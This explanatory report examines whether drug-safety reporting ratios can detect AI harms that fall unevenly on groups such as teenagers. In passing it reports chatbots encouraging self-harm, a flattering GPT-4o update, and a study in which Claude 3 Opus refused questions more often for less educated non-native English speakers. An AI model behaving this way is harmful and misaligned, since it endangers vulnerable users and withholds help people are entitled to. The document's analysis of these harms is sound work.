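Nobody has measured b for AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* predicts that public databases will over-represent sudden, dramatic harms to individuals who are vocal, well resourced and English-speaking, and miss slow or diffuse harms to marginalised or remote people. If that is right, b could be well above 1 for the groups most likely to be flagged. Groups that rarely report might never be flagged, and the guarantee doesn't help them because it applies only after a group has been flagged.

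### Where would the population shares come from?

Drug researchers get population shares mainly from surveys and prescription data. In the survey data that Rushovich and colleagues used, women's share of a drug's users correlated strongly with their share of its reports (0.74). In the Dutch study of ACE inhibitors, which used prescription data, women sent 52 per cent of the reports but were only about 45 per cent of the users, a share ratio of roughly 1.15. Even for medicines, such figures are often missing. *Sex, Gender, and the Regulation of Prescription Drugs* notes that prescribing rates by sex are usually unclear in a given country, and that the total number of prescriptions is not typically available either.

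Population shares are easiest to find for AI systems that make decisions about applicants. A bank knows who applied for a loan, and American lenders must report data to the government, which publishes it every year. Employers and benefit offices hold similar records, though outsiders may not be able to see them.

This comparison is harder for chatbots because, although the company has the most complete records, many teenagers may have given a false age. Suppose 3 in 10 teenage users are registered as adults, so that the company counts teenagers as 7 per cent of users when they are 10 per cent. If parents give the correct age when they report, and teenagers are harmed and reported at the same rate as everyone else, the share ratio is 10/7, or 1.43. That is as large as the false signal from publicity. A company that used the registered age for both reports and users would avoid this error,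 but it would then be comparing registered teenagers with "adults" who included many children.

A survey could ask people directly which chatbots they use, without depending on the company, but its estimates for small groups would be imprecise. In a random sample of 2,000 users, about 20 would belong to a language group that makes up 1 per cent of the total, give or take 9. If that group sent 2 per cent of the reports, its share ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.6, and the tests described above do not account for this uncertainty. The Berkeley team thinks standard methods can estimate the shares and update them as the population changes, but that seems optimistic for a product whose users can be anonymous.

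The analyst must also decide how to measure use. With vaccines the natural unit is a dose. For chatbots, counting users gives equal weight to a teenager who talks to one for three hours a day and an adult who asks it for one recipe a month. If teenagers are 10 per cent of users but send 20 per cent of the messages, a share ratio of 1.43 by user becomes 0.71 by message. Both could be useful, since the ratio by user relates to how often a teenager is harmed, while the ratio by message is closer to measuring whether the chatbot treats teenagers worse in a typical exchange.

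## Where does the comparison between drugs and AI systems fail?

AI systems break the assumptions behind reporting ratios in several ways. For example, a dose of a vaccine is the same product for everyone who receives it, while an hour with a chatbot differs between users. According to Fusaroli and colleagues, an analyst has to assume that the search found the right reports, that the people compared were equally prone to the harm and equally ready to report it, and that each report describes a separate event and reached the database independently. They think every analysis violates at least one of these assumptions but that the method remains useful when the violations are small, whereas some of the violations are large for AI systems.

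Reporting habits that depend only on the group, or only on the harm, cancel out of the ROR. The failures that distort a subgroup signal most are therefore those that change one group's reports of a particular harm. Hidden harms and people's reasons for using a product can both do this, and both are hard to correct for afterwards. Version changes and clusters of linked reports can distort a result as badly, but good records would help correct much of the distortion. Inconsistent coding weakens a signal more often than it creates one, and a shortage of products mainly undermines comparisons between products. This ranking is a judgment based on how each problem works, because nobody has measured these effects on AI reports.

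### Harms that the victim cannot see

A patient can see a rash, but an applicant refused by a lender's software can't see whether someone with the same finances got a loan. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* points out that people may not know whether a system treated them wrongly until they can compare their experience with other people's. An applicant who complains of discrimination is usually reporting a suspicion, and some groups have more reason than others to suspect it.

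Suppose a bank's software treats two groups of applicants identically. Both groups complain equally often about slow decisions, but one has faced discrimination before and suspects it three times as often after a refusal. The ROR for unfair refusal would be 3. The opposite error is harder to discover, because if the software discriminates against people who have no reason to suspect it, hardly any of them will report it.

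Other victims never used the system. In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into nude images, which circulated in messaging groups. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, describes the case. A drug can also harm someone who did not take it, such as a baby whose mother took it during pregnancy, but the mother usually knows what she took. A girl shown in a fake image may never learn that it exists if it stays in a private group, and if she does find it, she may not know which app produced it.

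The population at risk is everyone whose photograph someone might use. Comparing girls' share of reports with their share of the app's users would make no sense, because it would compare the victims with the people who harmed them. The ROR can be calculated without knowing the size of the population at risk, but it requires other complaints for comparison. People who have never used an app do not complain that it is slow or overcharges them, so nearly all of their reports would be about the same harm.

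Similarly, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* could not classify the trend in deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not disclose whom they target and failed attacks go unreported.

### Why people chose the product

VigiBase contains 167 reports that mention both insulin and ischaemic stroke, in which a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain. The expected number is 114. But doctors prescribe insulin for diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke. Drug researchers call this problem confounding by indication. When Fusaroli and colleagues kept only reports that gave diabetes or high blood sugar as the reason for treatment, the apparent link reversed, with 81 reports against 166 expected.

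People may choose a companion chatbot because they are lonely or depressed, and depressed people are more likely to harm themselves whichever product they use. The chatbot could then have a high ROR for self-harm without having caused any. Teenagers could likewise appear more vulnerable than adults if a larger share of its teenage users were already depressed.

Existing surveys don't establish whether they are. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* cites a 2025 survey in which 52 per cent of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, and 12 per cent used them for emotional support. In another, 35 per cent of American adults under 50 used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. The two surveys asked about different products and kinds of use.

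The table shows how large the effect could be. In this invented example, the chatbot is equally safe for teenagers and adults, but a larger share of the teenagers were depressed before they started using it.

| Reports about the chatbot | Teenagers: self-harm, other harms | Adults: self-harm, other harms | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|
| From people already depressed | 30, 90 | 60, 180 | 1.0 |
| From everyone else | 3, 60 | 36, 720 | 1.0 |
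| All reports | 33, 150 | 96, 900 | 2.1 |

The interval for all reports runs from 1.3 to 3.2, so it would count as a signal under the usual rule. An analyst who knew which people had been depressed could remove the signal by splitting the reports by depression, as with insulin. But if only half of the depressed people mentioned their depression, the reports that did not mention it would include 18 about self-harm and 105 about other harms for teenagers, and 66 and 810 for adults, which still gives an ROR of 2.1.

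The insulin reports have the same weakness. Among those that did not mention diabetes, stroke was still somewhat over-reported, though not quite significantly. This is probably because many reports leave out the reason for treatment. Fusaroli and colleagues therefore trust a stated reason more than a missing one. For the chatbot, that means comparing teenagers with adults only among people who say they were already depressed, which in this example would leave just 15 teenage reports of self-harm.

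Loneliness is also harder to adjust for than diabetes, because a companion chatbot might make a lonely person lonelier, whereas insulin doesn't cause diabetes. If the form recorded only how lonely people felt when they filled it in, an analyst who compared equally lonely users could miss some of the harm the chatbot had done. The form would need to ask how lonely they felt before they started using the chatbot, and their answers would depend on memory.

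### A product that changes without notice

A drug has a known composition and a stated dose, and its maker needs a regulator's approval for any important change. ChatGPT, by contrast, kept its name throughout 2025 while its behaviour changed a great deal. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* uses figures that OpenAI published for successive models to estimate how often ChatGPT gave an undesirable reply in conversations about suicide or self-harm: about 60 per cent of the time until July, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. OpenAI tested the models on deliberately difficult conversations, so the proportions in ordinary use may have been lower.

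Combining reports about different versions can create a subgroup signal if the groups used the product at different times. Suppose self-harm becomes 7.5 times less common after an update, as a fall from 60 to 8 per cent would suggest, and most adults start using the chatbot only after the update. For the old version, teenagers file 60 reports about self-harm and 75 about bad advice, and adults file 120 and 150. For the new version, teenagers file 8 and 75, and adults file 80 and 750. The ROR is 1 for each version separately. Combining the reports gives an ROR of 2.0, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

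A version number on each report would solve this, and the date of the harm would often be enough. A company can supply the version of its own product, but a business that builds on someone else's model may not know which version it is using. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Risks Count?* that providers can change a system without telling the organisations that deploy it.

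People who use the same version of an AI system still differ in how much they use it and what they use it for, so splitting reports by version does not give everyone the same exposure.

### One event and many reports

The VigiBase database contains 886 reports of anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, for the cancer drug docetaxel, where 101 would be expected. But 95 per cent of those reports list the same seven complaints, including hair loss, anxiety and pain, a combination that occurs only six other times in the database. Fusaroli and colleagues think the reports probably came from a single court case. After they removed every report with that combination, 67 reports of anhedonia remained, compared with an expected 97.

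News catalogues of AI incidents contain similar clusters. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained once duplicates and general stories about the problem were removed.

The AI Incident Database had the opposite problem: it had only 12 matching entries for 2025, but the team's software estimated that they covered between about 10,000 and 110,000 instances of harm. Almost all of that total came from two entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on a survey of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists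 whether harm from one model to many people should count as one incident or many as an unsolved question.

Like Georgia's copied complaints, linked reports make a confidence interval too narrow. In the earlier example where self-harm was truly twice as common among teenagers, the ROR was 2.0, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.1. If each event had produced four of those reports, the correct interval would be 0.8 to 4.8, and the result would no longer meet the usual rule for a signal.

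Reports of harm from a bad update need different treatment from copied reports, because each can describe a separate harm. The flattering GPT-4o update reached a great many people within days, much as a contaminated batch of medicine might. If it harmed 100 of them, an analyst should count all 100 harms but treat them as evidence about only one fault. If the update had arrived during the school holidays, when teenagers had more time to chat, teenagers might have seemed more vulnerable than they would be to the next fault.

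### Sorting harms into categories

Staff who code drug reports use one dictionary, MedDRA. It has more than 77,000 entry terms, each linked to a single preferred term, according to *Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials*. *Placebo-Related Adverse Events in Rheumatoid Arthritis* counts 24,289 preferred terms, grouped into 26 broad classes.

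AI has many short lists instead. The widely used MIT AI Risk Repository has 24 types of risk. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) proposes nine types of harm, with 69 subcategories, for AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. The paper compares this list with eight others and finds that the lists cover different harms. For instance, the list from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre, has no category for psychological harm, and the Alan Turing Institute's has none for physical harm.

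The AI Incident Database uses several lists, including CSET's, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. The definition of an incident also varies, since the AI Incident Database accepts near misses while the OECD requires actual harm.

Researchers have measured how well coders agree, though not always on reports of harm. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* found only one study of coder agreement for drugs. For AI, *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) tested a classification of security incidents, and *Unmitigated?* (2026) sorted passages from company documents.

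| Source | What the coders sorted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* | Adverse events, by MedDRA preferred term | Two coders differed on 12% |
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 AI incidents involving children, by type of harm | Alpha 0.73 |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Five AI incidents | Index 0.65 to 0.78, with most disagreement about harm |
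| *Unmitigated?* | Company documents, by the 24 MIT risk types | Average overlap between two people's labels, 0.48 to 0.64 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | AI incidents, by the 24 MIT risk types | Kappa 0.88 to 0.90 between two language models |

The measures use different scales, so they can be compared only roughly. Alpha, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement, and Jiao and colleagues cite a convention that only values above 0.8 support firm conclusions. Disagreement on 12 per cent of adverse events is a good result when coders have thousands of terms to choose from. Coders of AI harm reports had far fewer categories, yet most of the human coders agreed only moderately well.

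The last row suggests that language models with a written codebook could do better. One of the two models also agreed closely with a human coder on 100 incidents (kappa 0.92 across all labels). But both models came from Anthropic, so they may make some of the same mistakes. How incidents are written up also matters. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents, and rates its results for AI harms as weaker than those for security flaws. Its accounts of AI harms read like journalism, while those of security flaws read like engineering notes.

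Coding errors that affect both groups equally pull the ratio towards 1. In the earlier example of a true doubling, if coders wrongly file a fifth of self-harm reports under bad advice and a tenth of bad-advice reports under self-harm, the ROR falls from 2.0 to 1.6.

Errors can also create a signal if coders treat the groups differently. A 14-year-old Character.AI user died by suicide, and Jiao and colleagues coded the case as loss of life, which belongs to their physical category. Another team might reasonably have coded it as psychological harm. If coders tended to choose physical harm for teenagers and psychological harm for adults in such cases, a search for physical harm would flag teenagers.

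### When one product fills the comparison reports

A drug's reporting ratio compares it with thousands of other drugs, so no single comparator usually has much influence on the result. The chatbot market is much more concentrated. Graphite estimates that ChatGPT had more than 81 per cent of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) puts its share of all web traffic to generative AI at about 53 per cent, down from 76 per cent a year earlier. The two figures cover different services, and only the first includes apps.

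When one product dominates the reports, its information component (IC) has a low ceiling. If ChatGPT accounted for 80 per cent of all reports, it would also be expected to account for 80 per cent of the reports of any given harm. Even if every report of self-harm concerned ChatGPT, the observed number would be only 1.25 times the expected one, an IC of 0.32. Drug X, with 2 per cent of reports, could have reached 50 times the expected number. The ROR has no such ceiling, but it would compare ChatGPT with only a handful of smaller products with unusual users.

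A small chatbot is compared almost entirely with ChatGPT. If ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to self-harm twice as often as adults, while the small chatbot treated both groups alike, the small chatbot's ratio of RORs would be close to 0.5, and it would seem to protect teenagers. This problem goes beyond masking because the small chatbot's ratio largely reflects ChatGPT's behavior.

Adding more kinds of AI to the comparison does not help much. Allmendinger and colleagues merged three catalogues into 9,001 incidents and studied the 1,901 that they could match to companies' financial filings. Five companies accounted for 76 per cent of the matched incidents, including Tesla, whose incidents often involve driver assistance. Reports about cars would be a poor comparison for reports about a chatbot, especially among teenagers, because few of them drive Teslas.

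The between-group ROR avoids most of this, because it leaves the other chatbots out.

### Systems that respond to who the user seems to be

A tablet has the same contents no matter who takes it, although bodies process it differently. A chatbot's replies may change in response to clues in a user's writing about their age, sex, education or first language. A company can also vary the replies deliberately by applying stricter rules to users it believes are under 18. Drugs have no close equivalent. A doctor may lower the dose for an older patient, but the doctor makes that decision and can record it.

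If the clues lead to worse replies for one group, the resulting signal is genuine, so this difference makes a ratio harder to interpret but does not bias it as the others do. Suppose a chatbot recognises 7 in 10 teenagers and encourages them to self-harm half as often as it does adults, but mistakes the other 3 in 10 for adults. On average, teenagers would be encouraged to self-harm 0.65 times as often as adults, although the unrecognised teenagers would be encouraged just as often as adults. To separate the two groups of teenagers, a report would need to record both the user's true age and the age the system had assumed, which perhaps only the company knows.

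The group difference can also disappear or reverse overnight if the company changes how the system guesses. A signal from last year's reports may then reflect behaviour the system no longer shows.

### Where the method transfers best

In some ways, harm from AI is easier to investigate than harm from drugs. A drug report describes what happened to the patient, but nobody can replay what the drug did inside the body. A chatbot conversation can leave a complete written record of what the chatbot said. In examples from Dai and colleagues, a report about ChatGPT would include the transcript, and a report about an AI scribe would include both the scribe's text and the doctor's corrections. Investigators can also rerun the conversation if the company has kept that version of the chatbot.

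Companies also have records of use, while outsiders have only cruder substitutes. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* estimates monthly use of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from visits to their websites, but visit counts do not show users' ages or reasons for using the product.

Reports are still needed alongside these records. A transcript can show that a chatbot gave dangerous advice without showing whether anyone followed it. Automatic monitoring also misses some failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3 per cent of failures.

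Reporting ratios should work best where the harm is easy to see, people did not choose the system for reasons related to the harm, and reporters also send in ordinary complaints. The table applies these conditions to five cases. Its verdicts are inferences, because nobody has tried the ratios on these cases.

| System and harm | Can the reporter see the harm? | Does the reason for use distort the comparison? | Are there ordinary complaints to compare with? | Fit |
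|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe: wrong medicine in a patient's notes | Yes, if the doctor checks | Little, since patients rarely choose the scribe | Yes, other mistakes in the notes | Good |
| General chatbot: dangerous factual advice | Sometimes | Somewhat | Yes | Fair |
| Companion chatbot: self-harm | Often | Severely | Yes | Poor without a record of earlier illness |
| Loan or hiring software: unfair refusal | Rarely | Little, but applicants' circumstances differ | Some | Poor |
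| Deepfake app: sexual images | Only if the victim finds them | Does not apply, since victims are not users | Almost none | Very poor |

A hospital might want to know whether its AI scribe makes more medication errors for patients who speak a minority language. The hospital knows which patients the scribe recorded and can find out when the software changed. The same doctors report errors for every group, so differences in patients' willingness to complain matter less. Reports of other mistakes, such as misspelt names, serve as the comparison. But patients who take more medicines give the scribe more chances to make a medication error, and a doctor who does not speak the patient's language may miss the error.

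Drug-safety staff could record some harms from general chatbots in the existing drug-reporting system. *When generative AI goes off the rails* (Barus, de Canecaude and colleagues, 2026), a paper from five French hospital drug-safety centres, discusses adverse drug reactions that generative AI has led to. If someone takes a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice, staff can code the reaction in MedDRA and store it with millions of other reports, usually with the patient's age and sex. An analyst would still have to know which reports involved a chatbot.

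For loans and job applications, comparing decisions about similar applicants in the lender's or employer's own files would test for discrimination more directly than any ratio of complaints.

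## How could a subgroup signal be checked?

Suppose an analyst finds that teenagers have an ROR of 2 for self-harm. The easiest checks use only the reports already in the database. They can show that the signal is weak, but they cannot prove that it is sound. Stronger checks need an estimate of how often each group reports, or evidence that does not depend on reports.

### A complaint that should not differ by age

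A negative control is a comparison whose correct result the analyst already knows. Lisa Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, compared deaths among vaccinated and unvaccinated older people before flu season, when the vaccine could not yet have saved anyone. The vaccinated people's risk of death was already 61 per cent lower, so healthier people must have been more likely to get vaccinated.

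For chatbots, slow service could again serve as the problem that affects both age groups equally. In the earlier example, teenagers had a false ROR of 2.5 for self-harm because adults filed so many billing disputes. Suppose teenagers also sent 50 reports of slow service and adults sent 900. Against the same comparison reports, the ROR for slow service is (50/60) / (900/2,700), which is also 2.5. It should be 1, so something is wrong with the comparison reports.

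The same control would miss the effect of publicity. A news story that triples teenagers' self-harm reports is unlikely to change their complaints about slow service, so the ROR for self-harm would rise to 3 while the ROR for slow service stayed at 1. To detect publicity, the analyst needs a control that the publicity also affects, such as teenagers' self-harm reports about a product that could not have encouraged it. Autism reports about other vaccines served as this kind of control after the MMR scare.

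### Earlier dates and fewer products

An analyst can also recalculate the ratio using only reports that arrived before any publicity. The MMR signal disappears when this is done. Fusaroli and colleagues suggest comparing changes in the ratio over time with the dates of warnings and lawsuits, but note that a sudden jump can mean either a new problem or a change in reporting.

Early reports are few, so a real signal can fail this check. If only a quarter of the reports in the true-doubling example had arrived before the publicity, the ROR would still be 2, but its interval would run from 0.8 to 4.8, which includes 1.

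Removing reports about a dominant product can strengthen a signal. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports that had masked the link between venlafaxine and rhabdomyolysis, the IC rose from 1.9 to 2.8, with 255 reports observed and 36 expected. This check assumes that the removed reports had distorted the expected count.

Removing one product's reports can also show that a signal about a group comes from that product. Suppose the 40 self-harm and 50 bad-advice reports from teenagers, and the 360 and 900 from adults, cover every chatbot on the market. One companion chatbot accounts for 25 of the teenagers' self-harm reports and 10 of their bad-advice reports, and for 60 and 100 of the adults'. Without it, the ROR falls from 2 to 1, so the other chatbots show no excess. Teenagers may be at higher risk from the companion chatbot, or publicity about it may have prompted their reports.

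*Facial Skincare Adverse Event Atlas and Safety Signals From openFDA Cosmetic Reports* is a recent example of this kind of check. For five signals, it gives the share of reports that came from the leading product and from the top five products, and the year in which reporting peaked. Restricting the reports by hospital treatment would be a worse choice because it can introduce collider bias.

### How much uneven reporting would explain the signal?

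An analyst who cannot measure a reporting difference can still work out how large it would have to be to explain the signal. In the second case of the teenage example, self-harm is truly twice as common among teenagers, and the ROR is 2.0, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.1.

That ROR is the true ratio multiplied by a reporting factor, the second bracket in the earlier formula. The analyst does not know the factor but can try different values and divide the ROR by each one. The middle column shows what each value would mean if the other reporting probabilities stayed as in the example.

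| Reporting factor | Share of self-harm cases that teenagers report | ROR after correction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 4.0 (2.6 to 6.2) |
| 1 | 2% | 2.0 (1.3 to 3.1) |
| 1.3 | 2.6% | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.4) |
| 2 | 4% | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.5) |
| 3 | 6% | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.0) |

A factor of 2 removes the excess, and a factor of 1.3 is enough to bring the lower limit down to 1. In this example, a factor of 1.3 means that teenagers report 2.6 per cent of self-harm cases instead of 2 per cent, a difference that would be very hard to detect. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* applies the same reasoning to population shares in its β/b bound.

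A factor of 2 is plausible in some circumstances. Many FDA warnings had no clear effect on reporting, but the largest increases that Moore and colleagues found were all well above twofold. An ROR of 2 that appears during heavy coverage of teenagers and chatbots is therefore weak evidence unless someone can measure how the coverage changed reporting.

### Repeat reports and neighbouring streets

Cities have the same problem when residents report fallen trees or floods. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few incidents, or its residents may seldom report them.

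Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, use repeat reports of the same incident to separate the two explanations. The first report establishes that the incident exists. The reports that follow, up to the time of an inspection or a fixed cut-off, show how quickly residents report it:

reporting rate = repeat reports / total time observed after the first reports

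If several fallen branches produce 4 repeat reports over a combined 20 days, the rate is 0.2 a day, and the average wait for a first report would be 1/0.2, or 5 days. The calculation assumes that residents report independently and at a steady rate, and that the city records which reports concern the same incident.

The researchers applied a fuller version of this model to New York data containing 223,416 requests about street trees. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition was first reported after 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. People in some neighbourhoods reported three times as quickly as people in others. Places where people reported faster had slightly fewer incidents per tree, so the number of incidents per tree did not indicate how quickly people reported.

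Liu and colleagues warn that their method does not easily handle private problems, such as bedbugs in a flat, because the people who might report them probably talk to each other. Most chatbot conversations have only one witness, and if there are two, they may be a parent and child. The method could work for reports about a fake image that many strangers see, or a faulty chatbot on a public website.

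The model in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) needs only one report per place, but it relies on neighbouring places having similar problems. If people report floods in every area around one with no reports, that area probably flooded too. The model estimates the probability of a flood in each area and lets the reporting rate vary with features such as income and race. It assumes that nobody reports a flood that did not happen.

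The team tested the model on simulated floods, where the true answers were known. It recovered the effects of neighbourhood features on reporting well, with correlations of at least 0.91. It was much worse at finding the unreported floods, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Using real reports from three storms, Agostini and colleagues estimated that the average reporting rate was 24 per cent higher for white residents than for Black residents. But after Hurricane Ida, a version of their model that ignored these differences was just as good at predicting which areas would report later. The 24 per cent estimate therefore depends heavily on the model.

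For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to neighbouring streets might be people who used the same version in the same week, since a bad update could affect all of them. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would fail if the chatbot treated teenagers differently, which is what the analyst wants to find out.

### Matching two lists

Capture-recapture estimates how many cases are missing from both of two incomplete lists. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* (Rolland, Garnier and colleagues, 2021) compared one French hospital's records with voluntary reports from its staff. The records contained 460 cases of kidney injury caused by drugs, the reports contained 67, and 59 appeared in both.

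The hospital records therefore included 59 of the 67 reported cases, or 88 per cent. If they also included 88 per cent of the unreported cases, the total was 460/0.88, or about 522. A correction for small samples gives 521, so staff had reported 12.9 per cent of all cases. For the same type of injury, *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency* found that voluntary reports included only 6.1 per cent of cases.

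The method assumes that both lists use the same definition of a case, that the analyst finds every match, and that being on one list does not change a case's chance of being on the other. The last assumption is doubtful even in a hospital. Rolland and colleagues found that the reported patients were younger and had more severe injuries. If severe cases are more likely to be on both lists, the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too small.

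For a chatbot, the lists could be a regulator's complaints and the company's support file. In the case where self-harm is twice as common among teenagers, 2,000 of them experience encouragement of self-harm and the regulator receives 40 reports. Suppose the company has 200 reports and 4 appear in both files. This gives the correct estimate, 40 × 200 / 4 = 2,000. But if people who complain to one organisation are also more likely to complain to the other, the overlap might be 8. The estimate would then fall to 1,000, and teenagers would seem to be at no higher risk than adults.

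Matching the files would also be difficult because anonymous complaints about a chatbot have no unique personal identifier. A Taiwanese study of miscarriages after flu vaccination, *Adverse Events Following Pandemic A (H1N1) 2009 Monovalent Vaccines in Pregnant Women*, used each resident's unique identifier to link voluntary reports to medical records, and allowed dates to differ by up to a week.

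### Learning from the cases that people do report

Another method compares people who reported a harm with everyone else, including those who suffered the same harm but did not report it. In *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, Shanmugam and Pierson (2021) show that one can estimate how much more common a condition is in one group than in another without knowing how common it is in either.

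Their method treats the chance of a recorded case as the product of two parts. One depends only on a person's symptoms, and the other is the reporting rate for that person's group. Suppose a company has usage records for everyone. Among people who talk to its chatbot for hours every night, 2 in 10,000 teenagers and 4 in 10,000 adults report self-harm. Among everyone else, the rates are ten times lower in both groups. The method would attribute the constant twofold gap between the ages to reporting, and the tenfold gap to a real difference in risk between heavy and light use. If 20 per cent of teenagers and 10 per cent of adults are heavy users, the estimated ratio of harm is

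(0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.5

This method depends on three assumptions. Every recorded case must be real, everyone harmed within a group must be equally likely to report it, and people with the same symptoms, or here the same pattern of use, must face the same risk whatever their group. The third assumption is strong, because teenagers might be more easily harmed by the same conversation. Shanmugam and Pierson found in simulations that the method underestimates the difference between groups in such cases, so its estimate could still serve as a minimum. If teenagers were less easily harmed, the method would exaggerate their relative risk.

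The researchers applied the method to intimate partner violence in hospital records, a harm at least as private as most chatbot conversations. They estimated that this violence was more common among unmarried patients, which agrees with earlier research. They also recommend checking whether a more flexible model fits the data better. If it does, at least one of the method's assumptions is probably wrong, but a good fit does not prove that the assumptions are right.

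Both this method and capture-recapture can work when only one person knows about a harm. For chatbots, both would probably need the company's cooperation.

### What the company can see

A company can search conversations for signs of harm whether or not anyone complains. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively.

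These figures avoid reporting bias but have other errors. Suppose 0.15 per cent of both teenagers and adults show signs of suicidal planning, and software detects 90 per cent of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of adults without such signs and 0.3 per cent of teenagers without them, because it misclassifies teenagers' slang and jokes. It would flag 0.23 per cent of all adults and 0.43 per cent of all teenagers, a ratio of 1.85 even though the true rates are equal. To rule this out, the company would have to publish the software's error rates for each age group.

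A sign of suicidal planning also does not prove that the chatbot caused harm. To estimate harm, reviewers would need to examine the chatbot's replies and preferably find out what happened afterwards. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

Anthropic's Clio system sorts a batch of conversations with Claude models into clusters, which Claude then labels. It can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. Dai and colleagues argue that Clio captures different information than user reports do, since users report behaviour they found harmful.

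Outsiders usually see only the totals that a company chooses to publish, unless users donate their conversations. After Allan Brooks shared his, Adler ran OpenAI's own safety tools on them, and the tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. Donated conversations can show in detail what a chatbot did, but the people who donate them are as self-selected as those who file reports.

### Panels and surveys

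A panel recruits people before anything goes wrong, as Mozilla did with its RegretsReporter extension for YouTube users. In *YouTube Regrets* (2021), Mozilla analysed 3,362 reports from 91 countries and found that the rate of regretted videos was 60 per cent higher in countries where English is not a primary language. This comparison between countries does not establish that speakers of other languages fared worse within any one country. The volunteers still had to decide what to flag, and their standards may differ between countries.

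Researchers can reduce that problem by asking every panel member about harms at regular intervals. Comparing the answers with voluntary reports would also show how many harms the voluntary reports miss. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compares voluntary reports per dose sold with reactions found through active follow-up per dose used, for two eye medicines.

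An AI panel would need to be large to measure rare harms. A panel of 20,000 teenagers would include about 20 cases of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000, but only about 2 of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000. Measuring how often teenagers report encouragement of self-harm would therefore take a much larger panel than measuring how often they report bad advice.

Surveys have the same difficulty, and respondents may also conceal sensitive experiences. *Nothing but the truth* cites a face-to-face survey in Burkina Faso in which 0.78 per cent of 10,009 women reported ever experiencing severe physical violence from a partner. Many researchers believe such figures are far too low.

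A list experiment gives people more privacy. Half of them, chosen at random, see a list of harmless statements and say how many are true for them, without saying which. The other half see the same list with the sensitive statement added. If the averages are 1.50 and 1.58, about 8 per cent of people have had the sensitive experience. This assumes that the extra statement does not change how people answer the others. With 1,000 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, which is too large for the method to measure rare harms.

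### Changing only the user's stated group

A controlled test sends a chatbot the same messages many times, changing only what they say about the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara added short invented biographies to factual questions. Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, refused to answer nearly 11 per cent of questions when the biography described a less educated user whose first language was not English, compared with 3.6 per cent without a biography. Nobody had to notice or report anything, so differences in reporting cannot explain the gap.

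The same design could test whether a chatbot gives worse answers to someone who says they are 15 than to someone who says they are 35. If 8 per cent of its replies to adults and 16 per cent of its replies to teenagers were dangerous, a test with about 255 conversations per age would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 1 and 2 in 10,000, the test would need about 235,000 conversations per age, which software could still run.

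A chatbot may respond differently to a stated age than to the age on the account or the clues in a real teenager's writing. In October 2026 the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections for young users. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the protections did not work as promised. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the group found failures in five key areas and called the product an unacceptable risk. Those results are direct evidence about the product, but to find out whether teenagers fare worse than adults, testers would also need to send the same messages from adult accounts.

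A controlled test can confirm that a chatbot treats teenagers differently, but it cannot rule out that identical replies harm teenagers more than other users.

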